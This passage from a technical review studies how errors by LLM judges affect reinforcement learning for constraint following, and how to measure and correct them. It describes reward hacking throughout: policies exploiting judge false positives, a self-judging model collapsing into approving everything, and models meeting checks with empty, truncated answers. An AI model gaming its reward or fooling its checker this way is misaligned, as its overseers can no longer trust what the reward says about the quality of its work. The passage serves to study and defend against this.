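In the last row, only the judge's errors remain. They reduced the gain by 1.3 points with the smaller judge and 0.6 with the larger one, out of a possible 13.3. Using DeepSeek-R1's checklists reduced it by a further 3.5 and 2.6 points. RECAST is closer to the last row, because Guo and colleagues had their list of constraints before they wrote the instruction. That row is the best evidence for their conclusion, stronger than anything in their own paper.

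This result is also better than expected from the experiments with artificial noise. When Rad and colleagues flipped verdicts at random, a J of 0.7 preserved 73% of the gain from clean rewards. Here a J below 0.6 preserved at least 90%. One likely reason is that some of a real judge's errors apply to every response in the group and so add no noise to the comparison. Dash and colleagues pooled their error rates over all prompts, so their figures don't show how common such shared errors were. The policy trained on exact verdicts may also have been close to the limit of how much it could improve, which would have narrowed its lead over the others.

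It is less clear how far the result carries over to tone or helpfulness. A question such as "does the response contain exactly three bullet points?" has a definite answer, and Dash and colleagues let their judges reason at length before answering. Polished prose may well make vague advice look usable to a judge, but it is unlikely to change a judge's count of bullet points. The constraints Dash and colleagues used therefore probably gave the policy less to exploit than RECAST's judged constraints do.

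#### A judge can be too weak to teach anything

When a frozen copy of the untrained policy was the judge and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the checklists, the trained policy scored 73.83, which was no improvement. The same set-up gained 8.5 points with gpt-oss-20b as the judge. Dash and colleagues didn't report the error rates of the frozen copy, so the result shows that there is a lower limit on judge quality but not where it is.

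Gupta and Joshi cite more specific accuracy thresholds from *VerifyBench* (2026), a study of judges that compare answers with a reference. Training with judges that were right at most 81% of the time made a policy worse than it was at the start, while training with judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. These thresholds don't apply exactly to judges of constraints. If a policy meets 80% of its constraints, gpt-oss-20b's error rates imply that it judges correctly about 84% of the time, yet training with it still produced most of the available gain.

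A good judge can partly make up for a bad checklist. With the untrained policy's checklists, the smaller judge produced a gain of 1.2 points and the larger one 7.1. But this depends on what is wrong with the checklist. Gupta and Joshi report that in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2026), incomplete rubrics lowered performance gradually, while rubrics with negated criteria cut it from 23.4 to 2.9. A judge that answers a negated question correctly rewards the opposite of what the developer wanted, so a more accurate judge makes the result worse.

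### One verdict per constraint or one per response?

In their argument about averaging, Guo and colleagues assume that many small verdicts are better than one big one. Dash and colleagues compared training on separate verdicts with training on a single verdict from a holistic judge. With gpt-oss-20b, separate verdicts led to a higher IFEval score (84.20 versus 80.80), but with gpt-oss-120b, the single verdict did slightly better (85.58 versus 85.00). Averaging seems to help most when the judge is weak.

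Measured against the programs, the larger judge had a J of only 0.26 when judging holistically, yet the policy trained on its holistic verdicts gained more than the policies trained on separate verdicts. Dash and colleagues' explanation is that a holistic judge also looks at the content. Suppose a prompt asks for two science-fiction books and a closing phrase, and the response offers *1984* and *Brave New World*. The programs count two items, find the phrase and pass the response, while a judge might fail it because these books are often classed as political fiction. That verdict counts as a false negative, although it may be sensible. A low J can therefore mean that the judge and the reference measure different things, in which case J is a poor guide to what the policy will learn.

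Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Instructions are all you need*, made a similar comparison on instructions with one to five constraints. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO, using programs to check the constraints that rules can cover and various judges to check the rest. They also had each judge rank responses that met different numbers of constraints, and compared those rankings with human ones. The agreement column gives Kendall's rank correlation between the judge and human rankings on instructions with five constraints. A score of 100 means the two orders are identical.

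| Judge | Agreement | IFEval | CFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 61.7 | 36.0 | 41.7 |
| QwQ-32B, constraint by constraint | 74.8 | 72.5 | 46.0 | 51.1 |
| QwQ-32B, whole instruction | 73.2 | 69.9 | 45.0 | 45.8 |
| IF-Verifier-7B | 61.2 | 69.1 | 41.0 | 41.6 |
| Ren and colleagues' 7B classifier | 61.2 | 71.7 | 42.0 | 49.1 |

With the same model as judge, judging each constraint separately produced a better policy than judging the whole instruction at once on all three benchmarks, by 5.3 points on FollowBench. The ranking test had shown almost no difference between the two methods. The whole-instruction judge probably gave some kind of graded score, because a judge that only passed or failed whole responses could hardly have ranked partial successes so well. If so, the result compares two forms of partial credit and is only weak evidence about the strict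 reward.

The last two rows also show that a ranking test can fail to predict training results. Both small judges agreed equally well with people on five constraints, but training with one left the FollowBench score unchanged, while training with the other raised it by 7.4 points. Ren and colleagues trained their classifier to output the probability that a response meets a constraint, so its reward isn't limited to yes or no. Fan and colleagues found that such graded scores rank responses better, but the two judges also differ in other ways.

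Ren and colleagues trained the classifier without human labels. They used responses written with a constraint in the instruction as examples of meeting it, and responses written without it as examples of violating it. Some of these labels must be wrong, but a classifier trained on human labels was not significantly more accurate. Exact checks still helped. When the classifier also judged the constraints a program could check, the IFEval score fell by 4.2 points and the FollowBench score by 2.4.

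Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested the strict reward directly in *Replay Failures as Successes*. They trained three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on about 16,000 instructions, each with more than five constraints. They trained one version of each model with the strict reward and another with the constraint reward, and tested both on the same seven benchmarks. The versions trained with the constraint reward scored higher in 17 of the 21 comparisons, but by only 0.7 points on average.

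That difference is smaller than might be expected, given how often a false negative on a single constraint can deny a perfect response the strict reward. Either the judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, made few such mistakes, or training worked despite them. The same model also graded the benchmarks' judged constraints, so if the policy had learned the judge's preferences in training, that would have raised its test scores too.

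A third method from Zhang and colleagues outperformed both rewards. It takes a failed response, removes the unmet constraints from the instruction, and trains on the response as a success at the shortened task. It beat the constraint reward in all 21 comparisons while using only yes/no rewards. The method still relies on the judge, so if the judge wrongly marks a constraint as met, that constraint stays in the rewritten instruction and the policy gets full credit for violating it. Zhang and colleagues didn't test how often this happened.

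### When the judge changes along with the policy

All these judges stayed fixed during training. Dash and colleagues also had the policy judge its own responses with the same weights that training was updating, which avoids running a second model. The policy's IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 by step 400.

An update can raise the reward here by making the responses better or by making the model more likely to say yes when it acts as judge, and the training objective doesn't distinguish between the two. In the extreme case, which Dash and colleagues call "always-yes collapse", the model approves everything, so all the responses in a group tie and the model has nothing to learn from. The frozen copy of the same model had been useless as a judge, but the policy trained on its judgments was still at its starting level after 200 steps, so most of the damage seems to come from letting the judge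 change.

They then kept training the model on labelled examples of correct judging, collected several verdicts per constraint instead of one, and penalised yes verdicts on responses that had failed overall. After 100 steps, the self-judging policy scored between 74.77 and 75.56, depending on the strength of the penalty. Training it to judge its own recent responses, with its more confident verdicts as labels, raised the score to 76.27, and using eight verdicts per constraint instead of three raised it to 77.02. These safeguards prevented the collapse over a short run, but the gain of about three points is small compared with what separate judges achieved, and the method still needs a source of correct labels.

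### Wrong credit under a weak medical judge

A fixed judge can also measure progress less accurately as training goes on. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the share of newly credited medical criteria that a weak judge had credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%, so the same rise in reward came to represent little more than half as much real progress. Like RECAST's, this reward aggregates many separate verdicts, but aggregation did not prevent the errors from accumulating.

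A strong judge avoided this trend, but Gupta and Joshi report that judges that compared responses without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% of prompts. The policy had learned to satisfy more of the listed criteria while writing answers that these judges liked less. The judges may have biases of their own, but the result fits Dash and colleagues' finding that the choice of criteria can matter more than how answers are marked against them. In another example from medicine, Gupta and Joshi report that rubrics written without a reference answer produced a policy that scored 32.0 on the HealthBench benchmark, compared with 35.9 for rubrics written with one.

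### Hacking when every verdict is correct

Even a perfect checker can reward bad responses if the list of constraints is incomplete. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied training in which programs check every constraint, so the FPR and FNR are close to zero. They asked whether responses that pass the checks still answer the request.

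In one of their examples, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered a request with a substantive explanation that three strong LLM judges rated 9.33 out of 10. When the instruction also called for exactly five numbers, the model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The program correctly marked the constraint as satisfied, but the judges' rating fell to 2.00.

Yoon and colleagues then trained five small model configurations, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GRPO on 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. The reward was the share of constraints that the programs marked satisfied, which is RECAST's constraint reward without the judge. Average constraint satisfaction on the benchmark IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93, but response quality, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated on a scale of 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

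Quality fell most, by 2.05 points, on prompts where the model had failed the check before training and passed it afterwards. It also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model passed both before and after, so the constraints themselves did not make all of the loss necessary. The decline was steepest for constraints on individual words, which had been hardest for the models. Responses to these also became much shorter, and leaving things out is an easy way to avoid breaking a rule. The smallest model's average response on the benchmark shrank from 485 tokens to 152.

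The quality ratings need some caution, because the rating prompt lists depth and detail as criteria, and LLM judges tend to favour long answers anyway. But the trained models also did worse on three benchmarks that score responses against rubrics, where they scored higher than before training on only 14 of 45 measures. Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern in the publicly released OLMo 3 models. In all three pairs they compared, the version after reinforcement learning met more constraints but gave worse answers than the version before it.

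With a KL penalty strong enough to preserve the original quality, the smallest model's constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22 to 23.00. A different addition to the reward worked better. It gives a small bonus to responses that are about as likely under the original model as that model's own answers to the plain request, and no reward at all to responses with a suspiciously high likelihood. With it, average satisfaction rose to 34.64 and quality stayed at 4.59.

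These results complicate the comparison between judged and exact rewards. Dash and colleagues got their highest IFEval score by training on programs alone, but neither IFEval nor their maths benchmarks measure whether the responses still answered the prompts well. Their generated checklists can include questions about content, such as whether each bullet point is about Paris. A policy trained on such questions may score a few points lower on the formal constraints and still write better answers.

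Yoon and colleagues' experiments suggest that a fallible judge can help in this way. They gave a bonus to responses that passed at least one check and that an LLM judge rated above average. For the two models they tried, final quality was between 4.64 and 5.43, even when the judge was the untrained policy. RECAST's judged constraints include helpfulness and factuality, so its judge may also help prevent the policy from meeting a word limit with a letter to residents that contains no information about floods.

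## How can a team measure judge noise and limit its harm?

A judge's error rates depend on what it reads, so the relevant rates are those on the policy's own responses, both early and late in training. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), an LLM judge compared attempts at LunarLander, a simulation in which a program learns to land a spacecraft. In a test before training, the judge picked the landing on the intended side in 98% of left-versus-right pairs. During training, it agreed with the correct labels only 60% to 69% of the time, because nearly all early attempts crash and the judge had to rank one crash against another. A tone judge tested on slang versus formal prose could fail in the same way on letters that are almost formal.

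### What 200 labelled verdicts can show

Suppose a team draws 200 of the judge's verdicts at random from the current batch, and people label each constraint without seeing the verdict.

| | Judge: yes | Judge: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfied | 148 | 12 | 160 |
| Constraint violated | 8 | 32 | 40 |

The judge is right 90% of the time. Its FNR is 12/160, or 7.5%, its FPR is 8/40, or 20%, and J is 0.725. The standard error of J combines the uncertainty of the two rates:

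$$\mathrm{SE}(J)=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{40}+\frac{\mathrm{FNR}(1-\mathrm{FNR})}{160}}=\sqrt{0.0040+0.0004}\approx 0.067$$

This gives a 95% interval for J of about 0.59 to 0.86. The 40 violated constraints contribute 90% of the variance. Wilson's method, which suits small counts, gives an interval of 4% to 13% for the FNR and 10% to 35% for the FPR. The FPR is based on eight mistakes, so four more would have raised it to 30% and four fewer would have lowered it to 10%.

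The problem gets worse as the policy improves. Once the policy meets 95% of its constraints, 200 verdicts include only about ten violations. If the judge passes two of them, the estimated FPR is still 20%, but the interval runs from 6% to 51%. Separate estimates for RECAST's ten types of judged constraint would each use about one violation. Estimating an FPR of 20% to within five points takes about 250 violations, which means labelling about 1,200 verdicts early in training and 4,900 late in training.

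A second judge can reduce the labelling needed to find violations. The team can label every constraint on which the two judges disagree, plus one in ten of the rest, and count each label from the rest ten times. This keeps the estimate unbiased, but violations that both judges miss will still be rare in the sample, and each one will strongly affect the estimate. Creating violations deliberately is easier but less reliable. *Noise-corrected GRPO* balanced its labelled sets by corrupting half of the correct answers, for example by changing numbers, and such errors may be easier to catch than a policy's own.

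Human mistakes also distort the FPR. If people wrongly label 3% of the satisfied constraints as violated, about five are added to the 40 real violations. The judge correctly passes most of those five, which raises the apparent FPR from 20% to 28%. A second person should therefore check at least the eight apparent false positives.

### Errors that go together

To measure how strongly errors on one response are correlated, people have to label several constraints per response. Let e be the verdict minus its expected value given the truth:

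$$e_i=v_i-(\mathrm{FPR}+J\,t_i),\qquad \hat r=\frac{\text{mean of } e_ie_j \text{ over pairs in the same response}}{\text{mean of } e_i^2}$$

RECAST averages 8.6 judged constraints per response, so 200 verdicts cover about 23 whole responses. That is barely enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.2 from zero. Sampling whole responses also makes the error rates less certain, because correlated verdicts carry less information. At a correlation of 0.2, the interval for the FNR widens by about 50%. The interval for the FPR widens by only about 15%, since most responses have just one or two violations.

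Labeling several rollouts for each instruction helps because the team can measure how correlated the policy's successes are. Averaging over a long list of constraints helps GRPO only if that correlation is higher than the correlation among the judge's errors. The labels also show which errors the judge makes on every rollout in a group, and these do little harm to the ranking.

### Is the judged reward outrunning the truth?

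If the judge's error rates stay constant and are the same for every constraint, the judged part of the reward changes by J times the change in true satisfaction. J can't exceed 1, so the judged reward should rise no faster than satisfaction measured by a reference check on the same constraints. If it rises faster by more than sampling error, either the judge's errors have shifted in the policy's favour, or the policy is satisfying more of the constraints the judge assesses well and fewer of those it assesses badly. Both are reasons to stop training and read responses.

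The two measures should come from the same verdicts. In the example, the judge passed 156 of 200 constraints and people passed 160, a gap of two percentage points with a margin of error of about four points. Comparing human pass rates from two separate samples of 200 would have a margin of error of eight points.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tracks a different warning sign, the Matthews correlation coefficient between verdicts and the truth, and treats a fall during training as reward hacking. But the coefficient can also fall when the policy improves. For a judge with constant error rates of 10%, it is 0.80 when the policy succeeds half the time and 0.50 when it succeeds 95% of the time. Tracking the FPR and FNR separately avoids this false alarm.

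If an exact check exists, a team can run it on every response without letting it affect the reward. Agnihotri and Kapoor did this in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) while training Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems. Their judge, built by the company they work for, estimates the probability that an answer is correct without seeing an answer key. They adjusted its probabilities beforehand using 1,024 labelled responses from other models. Training with this judge raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 72.2% to 76.8%. Using the answer key as the reward raised it to 76.9%, while random rewards raised it by only 0.65 points.

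When training used only problems that the model mostly failed, the judge's logged scores were too high. On average, it gave answers a 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were correct. The policy trained with the judge still reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for the one trained with the answer key, a difference that could be chance.

During constraint training, a team can also have the judge grade the constraints that programs check, without using those verdicts in the reward. This gives thousands of verdicts with known answers at every step. They would show whether the judge is getting worse at counting or formatting, but not whether it is getting worse at judging tone.

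### Asking the same judge again

Repeated votes remove the part of the noise that comes from the judge's randomness. Suppose the judge wrongly answers yes to a violated constraint with some fixed probability on each vote. The table shows how often a majority of five independent votes makes the same error.

| Chance of a wrong yes, one vote | Majority of five |
|---|---|
| 20% | 6% |
| 40% | 32% |
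| 60% | 68% |
| 80% | 94% |

Voting over repeated runs of a judge corrects its occasional errors but makes its frequent errors more consistent. How much voting can help depends on how often the verdicts change between runs. In Lee and colleagues' repeated runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning rarely changed its label, so voting could hardly have altered its error rate. Llama 3.2 3B changed its label far more often, so voting could have helped more. A team can measure how often its own judge changes its verdicts by rerunning it on a few hundred items it has already judged, which requires no human labels.

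Majority voting could encourage reward hacking. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the policy didn't exploit an error that occurred only half the time, so inconsistent verdicts can give some protection. Voting would weaken that protection for any exploit the judge accepts more than half the time. With five votes, an acceptance rate of 80% would rise to 94%. Using the share of yes votes as the reward avoids this, because it reduces random variation but keeps the exploit's average reward at 80%.

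Changing the question between votes can correct some mistakes that repeating it can't. Agnihotri and Kapoor ask each question with the answer options in both orders and average the results, to cancel any preference for the option listed first. Reordering the constraints or the sections of the prompt could do the same for verdicts that depend on layout. Averaging won't correct a mistake that the judge makes in every layout, such as misreading "formal".

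### A better judge, or no judge

A stronger judge should make fewer systematic mistakes, but its agreement with a reference is only a rough guide to how well it trains a policy. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical, legal and financial tasks in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. Their reward is similar to RECAST's, since a judge answers yes or no on each criterion and the reward is a weighted sum of the answers. They screened 52 models as judges, chose 12 to train Qwen3 policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and had three frontier models score the results.

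A judge's agreement with frontier models did not reliably predict how well it trained a policy. On the full set of medical tasks, gpt-oss-20b agreed with the frontier models better than Grok 4.20 did, yet the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 0.37 when trained with gpt-oss-20b and 0.46 with Grok. On the harder tasks, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of roughly 0.76. Training with Gemma produced one of the best policies, while training with Qwen3 8B, the same model as the policy, left the policy worse than before. Agreement did help to identify very weak judges, such as LFM2 24B with an F1 of 0.54.

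F1 pools all the verdicts, so it doesn't show whether a judge can rank responses to the same prompt, which GRPO requires. A short trial run with two or three candidate judges may therefore be more useful than another benchmark. The trial needn't be expensive, since marking 1,000 medical responses cost $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, compared with $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6. Across all three domains, the policies trained with Gemma came within one point of the best on average. However, Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma after seeing the training results, and they never trained policies with the three frontier models as judges.

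A team can avoid the judge's mistakes entirely on any constraint that code can check. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, compared rewards from an LLM judge with rewards from a rule-based checker on maths. All four models scored lower when trained with the judge, by 1.2 to 11.5 points averaged over six benchmarks. With the judge, Llama-3.2-3B fell from 12.6% before training to 8.7% after. The rule-based checker also made mistakes, mainly by rejecting correct answers in unexpected formats.

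A partial rule can still help. A program can't decide whether a letter is formal, but it can withhold credit for tone if the letter is empty or contains a phrase known to fool the judge.

### Correcting the reward for known error rates

If a team knows the error rates, it can try to undo their effect on the reward. The expected verdict, as before, is FPR + Jt, where t is the truth about the constraint. Solving for t gives what Cai and colleagues call the *backward correction*:

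$$\hat t=\frac{v-\mathrm{FPR}}{J},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat t\mid t]=\frac{\mathrm{FPR}+Jt-\mathrm{FPR}}{J}=t$$

With an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20%, a yes becomes 1.29 and a no becomes −0.14. Individual values are further from the truth than before, but their average is right.

Standard GRPO cancels this correction if it comes before the group normalisation. Subtracting the group mean removes the shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor 1/J, so the advantages don't change. The papers therefore replace the normalisation, although Gupta and Joshi describe the correction as applied after it. Cai and colleagues subtract the average of the other rollouts in the group and divide by a constant or slowly changing number. *Noise-corrected GRPO* either uses Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, or divides by an estimate of the standard deviation that the true rewards would have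 had.

In Dr. GRPO, only the factor 1/J remains. Multiplying every advantage by this factor amounts to raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty, and Egashira and colleagues describe Cai and colleagues' method as effectively a change in learning rate. This can help because noise weakens the effect of the reward but not that of the penalty, though it doesn't make any single comparison between rollouts more accurate.

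Cai and colleagues' *forward correction* needs only the FNR. It gives a response a weight of FNR after a yes and FNR − 1 after a no. The average weight is then

$$\begin{aligned}\text{good response: }&(1-\mathrm{FNR})\,\mathrm{FNR}+\mathrm{FNR}\,(\mathrm{FNR}-1)=0\\ \text{bad response: }&\mathrm{FPR}\cdot\mathrm{FNR}+(1-\mathrm{FPR})(\mathrm{FNR}-1)=-J\end{aligned}$$

Each response's weight is its verdict minus a constant, 1 − FNR, whereas GRPO subtracts the group mean. On average, this pushes the policy away from bad responses and leaves good ones alone, which is the same expected direction as training on correct verdicts. Unlike in GRPO, groups with identical verdicts still affect training. If every rollout gets a yes, each is reinforced a little.

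#### What the corrections gained

*Noise-corrected GRPO* randomly flipped the verdicts of exact maths checkers and trained with Dr. GRPO. The scores below are percentages of correct answers. The two smaller models were tested on grade-school problems and the other two on the harder MATH benchmark.

| Model | FPR, FNR | Clean rewards | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10%, 20% | 74.3 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
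| Qwen3-0.6B | 40%, 50% | 74.3 | 48.4 | 56.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10%, 20% | 65.7 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40%, 50% | 65.7 | 35.0 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10%, 20% | 52.8 | 51.0 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10%, 20% | 52.2 | 39.5 | 45.2 |

The correction helped in every row but usually recovered less than half of the loss. In the third row, corrected rewards did better than clean ones, which removing noise can't explain. The paper suggests that the correction also acts as regularisation. A simpler possibility is that a larger weight on the reward would have helped the clean run too.

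With real reward models in place of artificial flips, the correction added 2.3 to 6.7 points on maths and 0.1 to 1.5 on code, though some of the smaller gains may be chance. Another test used standard GRPO with only the backward correction, which should change nothing according to the paper's argument. Accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. Adding the adjusted standard deviation raised accuracy to 79.1% and 75.2%, which is 2.6 and 2.8 points higher than with no correction.

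That adjustment has a drawback when rollouts are equally good. A judge with an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20% will, on average, reject one of five faultless rollouts. Most of the spread in their rewards counts as noise under the formula, so the divisor is smaller. The rejected rollout's advantage becomes −4, compared with −2 in standard GRPO, and the policy moves further in the wrong direction.

Cai and colleagues tested less random errors, using a checker that accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on the format. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% on six benchmarks before training and 17.6% after training on the uncorrected rewards. Training with the backward correction gave 31.2%, and training with the forward correction gave 31.9%. In another test, training Llama-3.2-3B on uncorrected noisy rewards cut its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school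 science questions, from 73.9% to 43.9%. Either correction prevented this loss.

They also estimated the FNR of a real rule-based checker during training. A small model, TinyV, rechecked about 10% of the rejected answers. Dividing the number it overturned by 0.1 gives the estimated number of false negatives in the batch. With the forward correction, the four models scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than with the rule-based checker alone. The estimate assumes the checker's acceptances are all correct, which is reasonable for string matching. A team using a lenient LLM judge would also have to recheck the yes verdicts.

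#### Would they work on a list of constraints?

Neither paper tested an average of many verdicts. If every constraint has the same error rates, the earlier algebra applies unchanged, and standard GRPO cancels the correction. With separate rates for each type of constraint, it becomes

$$\hat R=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{v_i-\mathrm{FPR}_i}{J_i}$$

This survives normalisation because it changes how much each constraint counts. It would stop training from favouring constraints that are easy to judge, but it would also add noise. With GPT-4o as the judge, a mistake on one of the hard disputed criteria would count nearly six times as much as one on an easier criterion. Fan and colleagues tried to equalise criteria in a similar way, and it made rankings from graded scores worse. 200 labels would also be too few to support it. With a margin of 0.13, as in the worked example, an estimate as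 low as GPT-4o's 0.12 on the hard criteria doesn't establish that J is positive. Removing such constraints from the reward, or giving them to a better judge, is safer.

The corrections haven't been tested on exploitable false positives either, and there is little reason to expect them to help, because they assume that every violation has the same chance of passing. If the judge always says yes on tone when a letter has a reference number at the top, letters that have one will still get a higher corrected reward. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a bias remains whenever errors depend on features of the response beyond its correctness, and they recommend making the checker more robust in such cases. Zhu and Kang found that the forward correction failed when answer keys were wrong, even when it used the true error rates.

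### Trusted checks during training

Using a trusted checker on some training steps can limit the damage from exploitable errors. Egashira and colleagues alternated their flawed checkers with the exact one. Where the flaw had caused a plateau, using the exact checker on one step in ten turned the plateau into a delay. Where the flaw had caused a collapse, one step in ten only slowed the decline, and the exact checker was needed on every second step to prevent it.

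In most cases the policy kept the exploited feature and learned to combine it with correct answers. The flawed checker then passed everything, which gave every response in a group the same score, so the policy learned only from the trusted steps. In the flood letter example, the policy would write formal letters that still include a pointless reference number.

For RECAST, one step in ten would be 20 of the 200 steps, or about 88,000 judged constraints if the batch size counts responses and 1.4 million if it counts prompts. Either number is far too many for people to label. At the price per verdict that Plesner and colleagues paid for Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model could judge them for very roughly $1,000 in the first case or $16,000 in the second. That model would be a stronger but still imperfect judge, and a policy might learn to fool it too.

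A team can need fewer correct labels if it chooses carefully what to check. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), Gupta and Joshi study training that uses the model's own majority answer as the answer key, which tends to collapse. They report that obtaining correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the problems were carefully selected, but not when they were picked at random. The successful strategy tended to select problems where the majority was wrong. For constraint rewards, a natural equivalent would be to label the constraints on which two judges disagree, though nobody has tried this.

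Several other remedies have worked on fixed responses, but no one has trained a policy with them. Gupta and Joshi list two ways of combining judges that account for errors the judges share. One beat majority voting on most benchmarks, while the other closed at most 11% of the gap to what independent judges would achieve. Another remedy is to train a judge on truncated answers so that it learns to reject empty openers such as "Thought Process:". This reduced the judge's false positives on these openers to 0.1%.

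By one count, only seven studies have tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. One of them, *AdvJudge-Zero* (2026), fine-tuned a judge on strings it had wrongly accepted. The average number of false positives in a training run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses seen with the original judge recurred. A new search still found strings that the fine-tuned judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time.
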